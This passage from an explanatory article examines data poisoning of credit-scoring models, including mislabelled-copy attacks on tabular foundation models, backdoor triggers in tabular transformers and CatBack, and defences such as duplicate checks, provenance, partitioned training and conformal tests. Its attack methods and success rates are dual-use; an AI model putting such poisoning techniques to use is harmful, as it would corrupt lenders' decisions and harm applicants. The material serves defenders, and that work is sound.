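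| Statistic | Change from one record | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00125 | 0.020 | 0.06 |
| Variance | 0.0037 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| Count above 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of defaults, if 10% default and one label changes | 0.04 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 |

Moving the mean by three standard errors would take 49 such records, or 2% of the table. A poisoned record with ordinary values would change these figures even less.

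Whether one record can do any harm depends on the model. In logistic regression, each record slightly influences every prediction. Models that predict from similar records can give a single record a lot of weight when the new case closely resembles it.

### Models that read the table when they predict

A conventional model learns from a table once and then no longer needs it, but a tabular foundation model reads the table's labelled records, called its context, each time it makes a prediction.

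The model turns each record in the context, and the new application, into a list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts these lists by comparing the records with one another. This happens in a single pass, without changing the model's weights. The result approximates the probability of each label, given the context and the kinds of table the model was trained on.

The two models in Alparslan's experiments, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, differ in the last step. TabPFN takes a weighted vote of the context records, with weights that add up to 100%. If the repaid loans together have 89% of the weight, the predicted probability of repayment is 89%. TabICL passes the new application's list of numbers to a small neural network, which makes the prediction.

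Some systems use only the records most similar to the new application as context. An exact copy of the application would then always be included, and the context would contain fewer genuine records.

### One mislabelled copy

Alparslan tested the simplest targeted attack on such models. The attacker knows which record the model will have to predict and adds an exact copy of it to the context with the wrong label. At a lender, the attacker could be an employee who records loan outcomes and also applies for a loan. An ordinary applicant would find this harder, because the label comes from the lender's ledger.

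The experiment used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numeric features. The contexts had between 432 and 2,400 records. For each of 1,480 target records, Alparslan replaced one to five randomly chosen context records with mislabelled copies of the target, and counted how many previously correct predictions changed. He also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned records:

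| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

As a control, he inserted the same copies with the correct label. This changed only one correct prediction across all datasets, models and numbers of copies, so the damage came from the wrong label rather than the presence of a copy.

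The attack hardly affected anyone else. Alparslan measured performance on the other test records by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random record of one class above a random record of the other. The AUC changed by at most 0.001 on average and by no more than about 0.01 on any dataset, so a lender who monitors only overall performance would not notice the attack.

The random forest's result follows from how it works. It consists of 100 decision trees, and each tree trains on a random sample of the table, drawn with replacement. The chance that a given record is in the sample is

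1 − (1 − 1/2,400)^2,400,

or about 63%. With the default settings, a tree keeps splitting until every group contains only one label. If the sample contains the mislabelled copy, and no other record has the same features, the copy ends up in a group with the wrong label. The target has identical features, so it lands in the same group. About 63 of the 100 trees then give the wrong answer, which is enough to change the prediction. The 16 targets that withstood one copy all had a genuine duplicate with the correct label in the table. Requiring at least ten records in each group would probably help, because the copy would then be outnumbered, but Alparslan used only default settings.

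CatBoost also uses trees, but builds them in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its average result with one copy was close to TabICL's, although different datasets were vulnerable. Logistic regression resisted the attack well because one record with ordinary values has little effect on its weights. However, switching to it for safety would mean worse predictions. Its average AUC without an attack was the lowest, at 0.885 compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

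In TabPFN, a single copy rarely had enough weight to change the prediction by itself. When one copy did change the prediction, it had 31% of the weight on average, but it also raised the combined weight of genuine records with the wrong label from 11% to 45%. Three copies together had 72% of the weight. Alparslan describes this as sound inference from forged evidence, because the model matches the new case to an identical record and cannot detect that the record's label is false.

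The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. One copy changed every correct TabICL prediction on two datasets and none on three others. On the "credit" dataset, one copy changed 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, but three copies changed 90% and 73%, respectively.

Alparslan included only datasets on which both foundation models already predicted well and chose equal numbers of targets from each class where possible, so the percentages are not estimates for tables in general. The experiment also doesn't show how well one copy would work in a context of 10,000 or more records.

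### Checking each application for copies

Searching the table for duplicates before the matching application arrives would miss a single copy. The search would find two or more copies, because they match one another. To find a single copy, the lender has to compare each new application with the context immediately before making the prediction.

This check found every copy in Alparslan's experiments. On clean data it falsely flagged 2.1% of records on average. The rate was practically zero on 19 of the 30 datasets, but 9% on one about spam, 19% on one about wine, and 29% on one about mammography. Some tables have far more duplicates. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* found that about 41% of the 1.77 million records in a collection of network traffic from household devices were duplicates.

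Flagging only applications whose duplicates have conflicting labels would have eliminated the false alarms in Alparslan's clean data on every dataset except mammography. But it would also miss nearly all the attacks with a single copy, because 1,463 of the 1,480 targets had no genuine duplicate for the copy to conflict with. It may be better for a lender to predict each flagged application again without the matching records, and investigate if the prediction changes.

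As Alparslan points out, a record that merely resembles the target would escape the check. The lender could also flag close matches, but how well this works depends on the number of columns. In the loan table, with 100 independent columns, a clean record's nearest neighbour is about 11 away, so a near copy stands out. With 2,400 records and only five independent, normally distributed columns, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.6 away, so a cut-off of 0.6 would flag about half of honest applications.

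### Four attacks compared

The attacker in Alparslan's study could write records and choose their labels. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compares attackers with different powers, using TabICL and an older version of TabPFN. The models had to distinguish harmless network traffic from attacks, using 2,000 labelled records as context. These are the results on one of two datasets, averaged over five runs:

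| Attack | What the attacker controls | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling malicious records as harmless, at the 20% setting | Labels | 98.9% accuracy | 88.2% accuracy |
| Backdoor in 10 of the 2,000 records | Features and labels | 95.9% of triggered attacks pass as harmless | 99.7% pass |
| Choosing which genuine records enter the context, 20% of them | Selection only | 99.6% accuracy | 99.7% accuracy |
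| Evasion | The record to be classified | Up to 38 points more successful than random noise | Up to 35 points more |

Without an attack, both models were about 99.8% accurate. Random relabelling did noticeable harm only when it changed hundreds of records, and then mainly to TabICL. In Alparslan's study, one relabelled copy was often enough because it was placed where it would influence the model's prediction.

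Selection was the only one of the four attacks that caused no systematic harm. The attacker filled up to a fifth of the context with genuine, correctly labelled records that lay unusually close to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even on the tenth of test records closest to the opposite class. This matters for screening because a record-by-record check would find nothing false in such a table. But the researchers tested only one way of choosing records, on two tasks that were very easy for the models, and they warn against generalising from the result.

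One of the study's backdoor triggers was an intentionally strong marker, far outside the columns' normal range, and a z-score check would flag every record that contained it. High success rates with such a trigger are weak evidence of how well poison would work if it had to pass screening.

The researchers also tested XGBoost, another method that builds trees in sequence. The backdoor never worked on it, but only because they trained it on the clean records. This shows that the attack worked through the context, but it isn't evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors.

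### Triggers made of ordinary values

Earlier work had shown that XGBoost is vulnerable. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested backdoors on four large tables, including one about loans. They mainly attacked transformers, neural networks that learn which columns to consider together.

Some of the triggers used by Pleiter and colleagues had a value outside a column's normal range. These usually worked with well under 1% of the records poisoned, but the researchers acknowledge that anyone inspecting the data could easily spot them. Other triggers combined common values from three columns in a way that no clean record did. These needed up to 3% of the records poisoned, and then succeeded nearly every time in most tests. Accuracy on clean records hardly changed with either kind of trigger.

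Range rules and z-scores miss a combination of common values. A frequency table may reveal it if the lender has a reliable earlier count. Suppose 20% of honest applicants have one of the values. Adding 300 poisoned records to the loan table raises that share to 22.4%, an increase of 6 standard errors. Adding 100 raises it to 20.8%, an increase of only 2 standard errors, which is too small to stand out among 100 columns.

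Counting combinations of values works better. If a screener sorts each column into ten equally common groups, a given combination of groups from three independent columns should occur about 10 times in 10,000 records. A hundred poisoned records sharing that combination would raise the count to about 110. A computer can check all 161,700 ways to choose three of the 100 columns, but there are about 75 million ways to choose five, so the method soon becomes impractical for larger combinations. Real columns are also correlated, so many combinations in clean data are far more common than chance would predict. The screener should therefore compare the counts with a trusted table, and look first at new combinations whose records all have the same label.

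Pleiter and colleagues also tried Spectral Signatures, a defence that needs a trained neural network. It takes the numbers the network computes internally for each record and finds the direction in which they vary most across records, much as SEVER does with gradients. Poisoned records tend to lie far out in this direction, and the defence separated them from clean records in most cases. It mostly failed when the attacker adapted the trigger to resemble genuine records with the chosen label. On a table of forest data, the poisoned records still formed a visible group, but some genuine records did too, so a defender could easily have suspected the wrong class.

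### CatBack and the outlier detectors

*CatBack* (2025), partly by the same researchers, spreads the trigger over all columns, including categorical ones. Every changed value stays within its column's existing range, so checks using limits learned from the table flag nothing. In most tests with 2% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded nearly every time.

The researchers ran two common outlier detectors, an isolation forest and DBSCAN, on the poisoned tables. DBSCAN groups records that have enough close neighbours and treats the rest as outliers.

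| Table | Detector | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | Isolation forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census data | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest data | Isolation forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest data | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

The isolation forest did worse than random flagging. It caught none of the poisoned records, while flagging 520 census records at random would have caught about 10 and flagging 9,296 forest records at random would have caught about 186. The poisoned records must therefore have looked more ordinary than most clean ones, possibly because the trigger shifts them all in a similar way and isolation forests miss records in crowded regions.

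DBSCAN flagged 18% of the poisoned census records but 56% of the clean ones. It did better on the forest data, flagging 23% of the poisoned records and 14% of the clean ones, but only about one in 30 flagged records was poisoned. The high false-positive rate on the census data probably means the settings were unsuitable, so a screener who chose them more carefully might get better results.

Spectral Signatures failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the researchers gave it the true poisoning fraction and used the attack settings they considered easiest to detect. They also trained models on Google's AutoML platform, which includes automated data cleaning. The backdoor succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets, and the platform gave no warning.

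The main experiments assume an attacker with access to the entire training table. When the attacker had access to only 10% of it, the success rate ranged from 52% to 100% and was lowest on the smaller tables. A broker who supplies a small part of a lender's data might therefore have a lower success rate.

Neither outlier detector compared the table with trusted data. With 2% of the records poisoned, a joint test of the column means might have detected a shift in many columns at once. A check of the labels alone may detect little. Suppose 10% of the lender's borrowers default, and an attacker changes 200 randomly chosen records and labels them all "repaid". The share of repaid loans rises from 90% to 90.2%, which is less than one standard error. Labelling them all "defaulted" would raise the default rate to 11.8%, a shift of 6 standard errors, but an attacker who wants a loan has no reason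 to do that.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single record can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear models and a common type of neural network. The attacker needs to know some general facts about the data and the training, but doesn't need to see any of the other records. Linear models are therefore not safe from every one-record attack, even though logistic regression resists a mislabelled copy.

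The proof requires a record whose size grows with the number of clean records, and range rules limit this size. In experiments that included tables, much smaller records were enough. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether screening would catch them.

### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

Suppose 100 borrowers each asked for exactly 7,310 dollars, and all of them repaid. An attacker could have invented them, or they could be customers of a dealer who sells a scooter at that price and checks buyers carefully. The table would look the same in both cases, and the model would learn the same thing from it.

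Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument about images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels correct. A model trained on these photographs tended to mistake other things in hats for cats. But a collection that nobody had tampered with could also contain many photographs of cats in hats. Some triggers occur without any attacker. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, associate tennis balls so strongly with their label that adding a small one to another picture can change the prediction.

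Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Every defence must therefore assume something, and it can fail when the assumption is wrong:

| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned records form a separate group inside the trained model | The attacker makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker uses a different but still inconspicuous trigger |
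| Poisoned records don't help the model predict clean ones | The poisoned records have correct labels |
| Patterns shared by many records are enough for good predictions | Rare patterns matter too, as they often do in real data |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training record with that feature changes the predictions for other records that have it. An effective trigger should score highly, because it has to change the model's prediction completely with only a few poisoned records. If some natural feature is stronger, an attacker could use that instead.

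To estimate these effects, the researchers trained 100,000 models for each test, each on a random subset of a collection of small images. They then searched for groups of images that strongly influenced one another's predictions, and removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the collection. In all eight tests, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to at least 83%, from as low as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points.

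Models for tables are much faster to train. If one takes a tenth of a second, 100,000 take less than three hours. But the experiments used only images, and the method can fail when there is a lot of poison. In one test with 5% poison, half the data contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller samples solved the problem, but a lender wouldn't know in advance which sample size to use.

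The argument leaves open the possibility of detecting backdoors, and the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues are evidence that it can be done. The argument is also weaker for a loan table than for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues stress that almost nothing is known formally about how images are distributed, whereas a lender knows each column's units and usual distribution, and how some columns depend on others. The lender can also look outside the table, for example by asking the dealer for the scooters' sales receipts.

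Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit. They consider a detector that must work for every possible clean distribution and every backdoor that differs sufficiently from it. Let K be the number of different records that could occur, α the highest acceptable probability of a wrong verdict, and β the greatest permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. With L = ln(1/(2α)), the table must have at least

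N = √(L²/4 + (βK − 1)L) − L/2

records, even if the detector knows the clean distribution exactly.

Suppose the lender accepts an error probability of 10% and an overlap of 10%. A table of 10,000 records is then large enough only if there are at most about 620 million possible records. Four columns with 200 values each already allow 1.6 billion. With 100 yes-or-no columns, the lender would need about 450 trillion records.

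The number is so large because poisoned records can look normal individually. If all possible records are equally common in clean data and the poisoned ones come from an arbitrary tenth of them, the only clue is that some records repeat sooner than expected. When there are enormous numbers of possible records, repeats are too rare to help.

Some loan applications are far more common than others, and a lender doesn't need a detector that works on every possible table. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios. They also object that almost all evaluations of defences use only models that contain a backdoor, so the results can't show how often a defence would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

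## Deciding what to do with a flag, and what to add to the statistics

No detector works on every possible table, but a lender still has to act on the flags its checks produce. Many of these flags will be wrong because clean records greatly outnumber poisoned ones.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a check finds 60% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In the loan table, it flags 60 of the 100 poisoned records and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 38% of its 159 flags are right. If only 10 records are poisoned, it flags 6 of them and about 100 clean ones, and 6% of the flags are right. With a poisoning fraction ε, a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct flags is

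εt / (εt + (1 − ε)f).

| Poisoned records in 10,000 | Correct flags, 1% false alarms | Correct flags, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 86% |
| 10 | 6% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 6% |

The table keeps the detection rate for poisoned records at 60% even where the check raises fewer false alarms. In practice, a stricter limit usually lowers the detection rate.

Combining two such checks can help. If their errors are independent, requiring both flags selects 36 poisoned records and about one clean one, while requiring only one selects 84 poisoned records and 197 clean ones. Real checks are rarely independent. An applicant with an unusual income often triggers several of them, so a second flag adds less evidence than it would if the checks were independent.

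The total number of flags can also suggest that something has changed. A clean table would produce about 100, give or take 10, so 159 would be strong evidence of a change, while 106 would not. This comparison is reliable only if the lender has measured the false-alarm rate on a trusted table. If the true rate is 1.5% rather than 1%, a clean table would produce about 150 flags, and 159 would be unremarkable.

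### Setting the limit

A lender can set the limit by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it may prevent. Suppose a review costs $25 in staff time and always correctly determines whether a record is poisoned, and a poisoned record that reaches the model costs $500 on average. A review is then worth its cost if the record has at least a 5% chance of being poisoned.

What matters is this chance among the extra records that a looser limit adds:

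| Limit | Poisoned records found | Clean records flagged | Extra reviews | Poisoned share of the extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 10 | | |
| Medium | 60 | 99 | 109 | 18% |
| Loose | 75 | 495 | 411 | 4% |

The medium limit is better than the loose one, because the 411 reviews that the loose limit adds would cost 10,275 dollars and prevent only 7,500 dollars in losses. This is true even though 13% of all flags under the loose limit are right, which is above the break-even point of 5%. If just 10 records were poisoned, the lender should keep the strict limit, because moving to the medium one would add 92 reviews and find only two more of those records.

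The right limit therefore depends on a poisoning fraction that the lender doesn't know. The average loss is also uncertain, because one mislabelled copy of an application could get a $10,000 loan approved. If every poisoned record did that much damage, the break-even point would fall to 0.25%.

Reviewers also have limited time. At 20 minutes a record, 159 flags take 53 hours, so a team with 20 hours can read 60 of them. If the team starts with the highest scores, an attacker could fill the queue with absurd records so that nobody reaches the harmful ones. It is safer to choose perhaps 15 of the 60 at random from all the flags, and to limit how many of the others come from any one broker.

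### Responses to a flag

A flag is a reason to look at a record, and there are several things a lender can do next:

| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the record to its source | Someone can check a payslip, ledger or upload log | The source may also be false |
| Quarantine it | The evidence is incomplete | Nobody ever reviews it |
| Correct it | An independent source gives the true value | A guess makes a false record look normal |
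| Delete it | A reviewer has confirmed that it is false | The reviewer may be wrong |
| Reject the whole dataset | The false records are too many or too hard to separate | The lender loses a large amount of good data |

Tracing should usually come first, because it is the only response that produces new evidence. If a payslip confirms an income of $340,000, the record can stay. If the payslip shows $34,000, the lender can correct the income but should also ask who entered the wrong figure and check that person's other records.

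Quarantine means moving the record to a separate store and training without it until someone decides what to do with it. It needs a deadline, because a record left there indefinitely is effectively deleted. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises organisations not to store suspicious data. That makes sense for the training database, but a lender should keep a copy elsewhere as evidence.

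Replacing a suspicious income with the column mean is a poor correction. It removes the sign that something was wrong, and if the attacker also changed the label, the false label stays.

### Automatic deletion

The NSA guidance also recommends removing suspicious data points with anomaly detection and cleaning the data before every training run. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, an overview of such methods, warns that methods with a high false-alarm rate may filter out legitimate but unusual examples.

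A low overall rate can hide this problem. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 clean applicants are farmers, whose incomes vary widely from year to year. A check that flags 40 farmers and 59 other clean applicants has a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet deleting the flagged records would remove a fifth of the farmers. The lost records would mostly come from very good or very bad years, so the model would learn little about how farmers repay after a failed harvest. If the lender then recalculated the limits from the remaining records, they would be narrower, and a second round of filtering would remove still more farmers. A screener should therefore report the false-alarm rate for each important group as well as for the whole table.

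An attacker can also use automatic deletion to get rid of good data. Suppose the lender discards a broker's entire upload if the checks flag more than 5% of it. If a broker has 500 honest applications and an attacker submits 27 absurd ones through the same broker, the lender loses all 500 honest records. If the lender deletes every record in a group of duplicates, anyone who can submit a copy of a record can remove the original.

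Reviewing flagged records before deleting them prevents both problems. The reviewer should look for what the records have in common, such as an upload time or a login, and make sure the lender can restore any that are deleted.

### What a screening report must contain

"We screened the data and found nothing suspicious" could describe three months of work or a glance at a PSI report. A useful report gives enough detail for another person to repeat the screening and disagree with it. For the loan table, it might contain:

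| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Export of 1 July, 10,000 rows, with its hash |
| Reference | Export of 1 April, with 300 records checked against payslips |
| Limits | Three standard deviations of log income, set before the July export |
| Number of tests | 300, with a Bonferroni cut-off of 3.8 |
| Flags | 159 records, listed by check and by broker |
| Resolution | 57 false, 90 genuine, 12 still in quarantine |
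| Planted records | 30 of 50 found |

The report should list who could write to the reference dataset, since an attacker may have poisoned that too. It should also list the tests that found nothing, because three flagged columns are more likely to be due to chance after 2,000 tests than after 10. If the screener changed a limit after seeing the data, the report should give the old limit, the new one and the reason.

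Planted records are false records that the defender adds to a copy of the table to test the screening. A colleague creates them and hides the list from the screener until the screening is finished. If the screener finds 30 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Even if the screener finds all 10 records in a smaller test, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%.

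The detection rate can be used to estimate how much poison remains. If the screening finds 60% of false records and reviewers confirm 57, the table originally contained about 95, so about 38 remain. The confidence interval for the detection rate gives a range of about 20 to 67 remaining records.

This assumes that the planted records resemble the attacker's. Someone who finds 50 planted incomes of a billion dollars might still miss relabelled loans. The colleague should therefore plant several kinds of record, such as impossible values, repeated ordinary values and false labels, and the report should give the result for each.

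### Provenance, hashes and write access

Provenance records show where each value came from, who changed it and when. They can reveal changes that leave the statistics normal. For example, an employee who relabels one defaulted loan as "repaid" barely affects the repayment rate, but the log shows an edit with no matching payment.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different code, so the lender can check whether an export has changed since someone calculated its hash. The lender should store the hash where people with write access to the table can't replace it. A separate hash for each record also shows which records changed.

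The NSA guidance describes a stricter system. The original data carry a digital signature, which identifies the signer and stops matching if anyone alters the data. Each person who revises the data signs the revision. The organisation records all changes in an append-only ledger, where a correction is a new entry and the old value remains visible. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation stops the training and audits the database.

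Hashes and signatures can't show that the original data were true. If an applicant enters a false income, the system will faithfully preserve it.

The NSA guidance also describes attackers who edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that it captures their changes before anyone can correct them. It cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A lender that exports its table at midnight on the first day of each quarter has the same weakness. It can export at an unannounced time instead, or freeze the records and review recent edits before exporting.

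Alparslan argues that, for tabular foundation models, write access to the table amounts to access to the model's predictions. He recommends limiting both people and the programs that choose which records the model reads to the access they need for their work. A lender could, for instance, prevent employees who record loan outcomes from editing any record connected with their own applications.

He also recommends logging the records used for each prediction and where they came from. The log would keep a poisoned record even after an attacker deleted it from the table, which may deter some attackers who know about the log. If the model reads 2,400 records for every prediction, a lender could avoid storing them all each time by saving numbered versions of the table and logging only the version number.

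### Limiting and testing each contributor

A cap on each contributor's share limits the damage even if the lender detects no false records. If no broker may supply more than 2% of the loan table, one dishonest broker controls at most 200 records. The cap also discards 800 records from an honest broker who submits 1,000. Keeping all 1,000 but giving each a fifth of the normal weight in training has a similar effect and preserves their variety. Caps are less useful against someone with several accounts, so the lender has to verify who owns each one.

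Earlier comparisons identified brokers whose records had unusual statistics. Retraining without one broker's records measures their effect on the model. With 20 brokers, the lender trains one model on the full table and 20 more, each without one broker's records. If the full model approves an applicant but the model trained without broker 7's records refuses them, someone should read the records from broker 7 that most resemble the application. An honest specialist can have the same effect, because a model trained without the only broker for farm loans has few examples of farmers to learn from.

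This method can expose a targeted attack only if the lender tests the application the attacker cares about, so it makes sense to compare the 21 models on every new application. With a tabular foundation model, this requires no retraining, only 20 extra predictions with different records left out.

The same idea can be applied to one record at a time. RONI, an early method included in NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), excludes a training record if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. On the loan table, this could take 10,000 rounds of training, and the effect of one record on overall accuracy is usually too small to measure. Groups of records from the same source are easier to test.

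A verified holdout is a set of records that the lender has checked against outside documents and never uses for training. It gives a more trustworthy measure of accuracy than a random part of the suspect table, whose labels may be false. If a model is 90% accurate on 500 verified records, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a fall of four points would be clear evidence of a problem. An attack on one applicant would not show up in this accuracy figure.

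### Training that tolerates some poison

Robust training is meant to limit the effect of any poison that gets through. TRIM, for example, fits the model only to the records with the smallest errors. Vassilev and colleagues also list differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence.

Suppose changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^c. Changing k records can then multiply it by at most

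e^(kc).

With c = 0.1, five poisoned records could raise a 10% chance of approving a bad loan to at most about 16%. But with 100 poisoned records, the upper limit is about 22,000 times the original chance, which is too high to be useful. A smaller c gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

Partitioned training gives a different kind of guarantee. NIST includes one version, Deep Partition Aggregation, among its certified defences, meaning defences with a proven limit on what an attacker can do. It works as follows:

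1. Divide the records into groups that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on each new application.

Suppose the lender makes 50 groups of about 200 records, and 38 models predict "repaid" while 12 predict "defaulted". Each added record enters one group and can change at most one vote. After 12 changed votes, the result is 26 to 24, so the prediction is safe against any 12 added records, whatever they contain. If a models win v votes and the others win w, the number of added records that can't change the result is the largest whole number below

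(v − w) / 2.

The method must assign each record to a group independently of the other records, for instance by hashing its application number. If it used row positions, one extra row could shift many records into different groups and affect many models at once.

A random forest also combines the votes of many models, but its trees share records, so one mislabelled copy could reach about 63 of 100 trees in Alparslan's experiment. If each model were trained on a separate group of records, the copy would reach only one model in 50.

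The guarantee is much less useful against 100 poisoned records. To withstand them, the lender would need at least 201 models that all agreed, each trained on only about 50 records. Models trained on so little data would often be wrong, so their vote could be wrong even if the guarantee showed that poison couldn't change it.

Grouping by broker can protect against a large number of records from one source. If each of 20 brokers has its own model and the vote is 15 to 5, four dishonest brokers can't change the result, however many records they supply. The drawback is that each model learns from only one broker's customers.

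### Testing the poison's effect on the model

Some tests look for signs that the data have changed what a model learns. *Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example, DIVA, designed for defenders who have no trusted data. DIVA assumes that poison lowers a model's accuracy on clean data while its accuracy on the poisoned table stays fairly high.

DIVA trains a classifier on the suspect table and measures its accuracy there. It then estimates what the accuracy would be on clean data, using about two dozen measures of how hard the table is to classify, such as how much the classes overlap. Chang and colleagues fitted the formula for this estimate on other datasets whose clean accuracy they knew. If the measured accuracy exceeds the estimate by more than a chosen margin, DIVA flags the whole table. A 5% tolerance, for example, gives a margin of 4.5 percentage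 points when the measured accuracy is 90%.

The estimate is the weak part. On ten real datasets, its typical error was 10 to 12 points, more than twice that margin. DIVA's AUC is here the probability that it scores a poisoned dataset above a clean one, and guessing would give 0.50. The AUC was 0.76 and 0.78 for two label-flipping attacks and 0.60 for an attack that adds records.

On artificial datasets of normal difficulty, DIVA raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean datasets. It caught 62% of the datasets with 20% poison, but only 10% of those with 5%. With the same margin, it also flagged 28% of clean datasets that were hard to classify, as a lender's table may well be. DIVA relies on a general fall in accuracy, so it isn't suited to finding a backdoor or an attack on one applicant.

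Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, focus on backdoors and assume that the defender has some clean data. Their Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For each input, it finds the labels that are plausible under each model. A label is plausible if it fits the input better than at least a small share (such as 5%) of known examples fit their own labels. If the two models have no plausible label in common, the test flags the input.

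Suppose an application asks for 7,310 dollars, the amount that serves as a trigger. The clean model considers only "defaulted" plausible, and the poisoned model considers only "repaid" plausible, so the test flags the application. If the clean data are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and the two datasets are independent, the probability of a false alarm at a 5% threshold is at most

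1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

In experiments with photographs and traffic signs, the actual error rates were lower. With 1% poison and a 5% threshold, the test missed 1.4% of triggered photographs and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It missed 1.7% of triggered traffic signs and raised no false alarms. Against Witches' Brew, an attack on single images that succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, its miss rate was 9% and its false-alarm rate was 3%.

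Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that effective poisoning is always detectable. This is compatible with the argument that a trigger can look like a natural feature, because their proof assumes clean data is available for comparison. The proof also depends on a demanding definition of "effective". The attacker's label must be implausible under the clean model, and every other label must be implausible under the poisoned model, so no label is plausible under both.

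Many attacks on a lender would not meet the test's condition. If income and age predict default only weakly, both "repaid" and "defaulted" may be plausible under the clean model for most applicants. An attacker could then change which label is more likely and get the loan approved without triggering the test. Drift could also cause false alarms, because models trained before and during a recession may legitimately make different predictions. The researchers did not try the test on tabular data.

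### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy describes different measures for each kind of attack:

| Attack | Measures NIST describes |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Monitoring the model's performance, data sanitization, robust training |
| Targeted | Access controls, data sanitization and validation, proof of provenance and integrity, differential privacy |
| Backdoor | Data sanitization, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the trained model, certified defences |

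NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously difficult to defend against. For backdoors, it notes that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. It also notes that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed triggers. A lender therefore can't assume that one of these defences will work on its tabular data.

The NSA (2025) released more practical guidance on 22 May 2025, jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends asking data suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. A lender could require this in its contracts with brokers and data vendors, although an honest supplier may not know that its data are poisoned.

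It says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This may be true of most attacks, but the advice could mislead a screener because an attacker who knows the rule can change the data slowly, as in the boiling frog strategy. The lender should check gradual changes against an outside source, such as published wage growth.

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison. Doubling the loan table's 9,900 clean records would roughly halve the poisoning fraction, which should weaken an indiscriminate attack. The added records may do little against a mislabelled copy of one application, since they are unlikely to resemble that application as closely as the copy does.

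As Alparslan notes, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have measures to prevent and detect attacks on their training and input data. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 doesn't prescribe particular statistical tests or a minimum detection rate.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that new legislation has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

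The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, and input data as data from which a system produces an output. The table that a tabular foundation model reads at prediction time resembles both, and Alparslan leaves its classification to lawyers. Article 15(5) covers attacks on both kinds of data, so a lender would be wise to protect the table either way.
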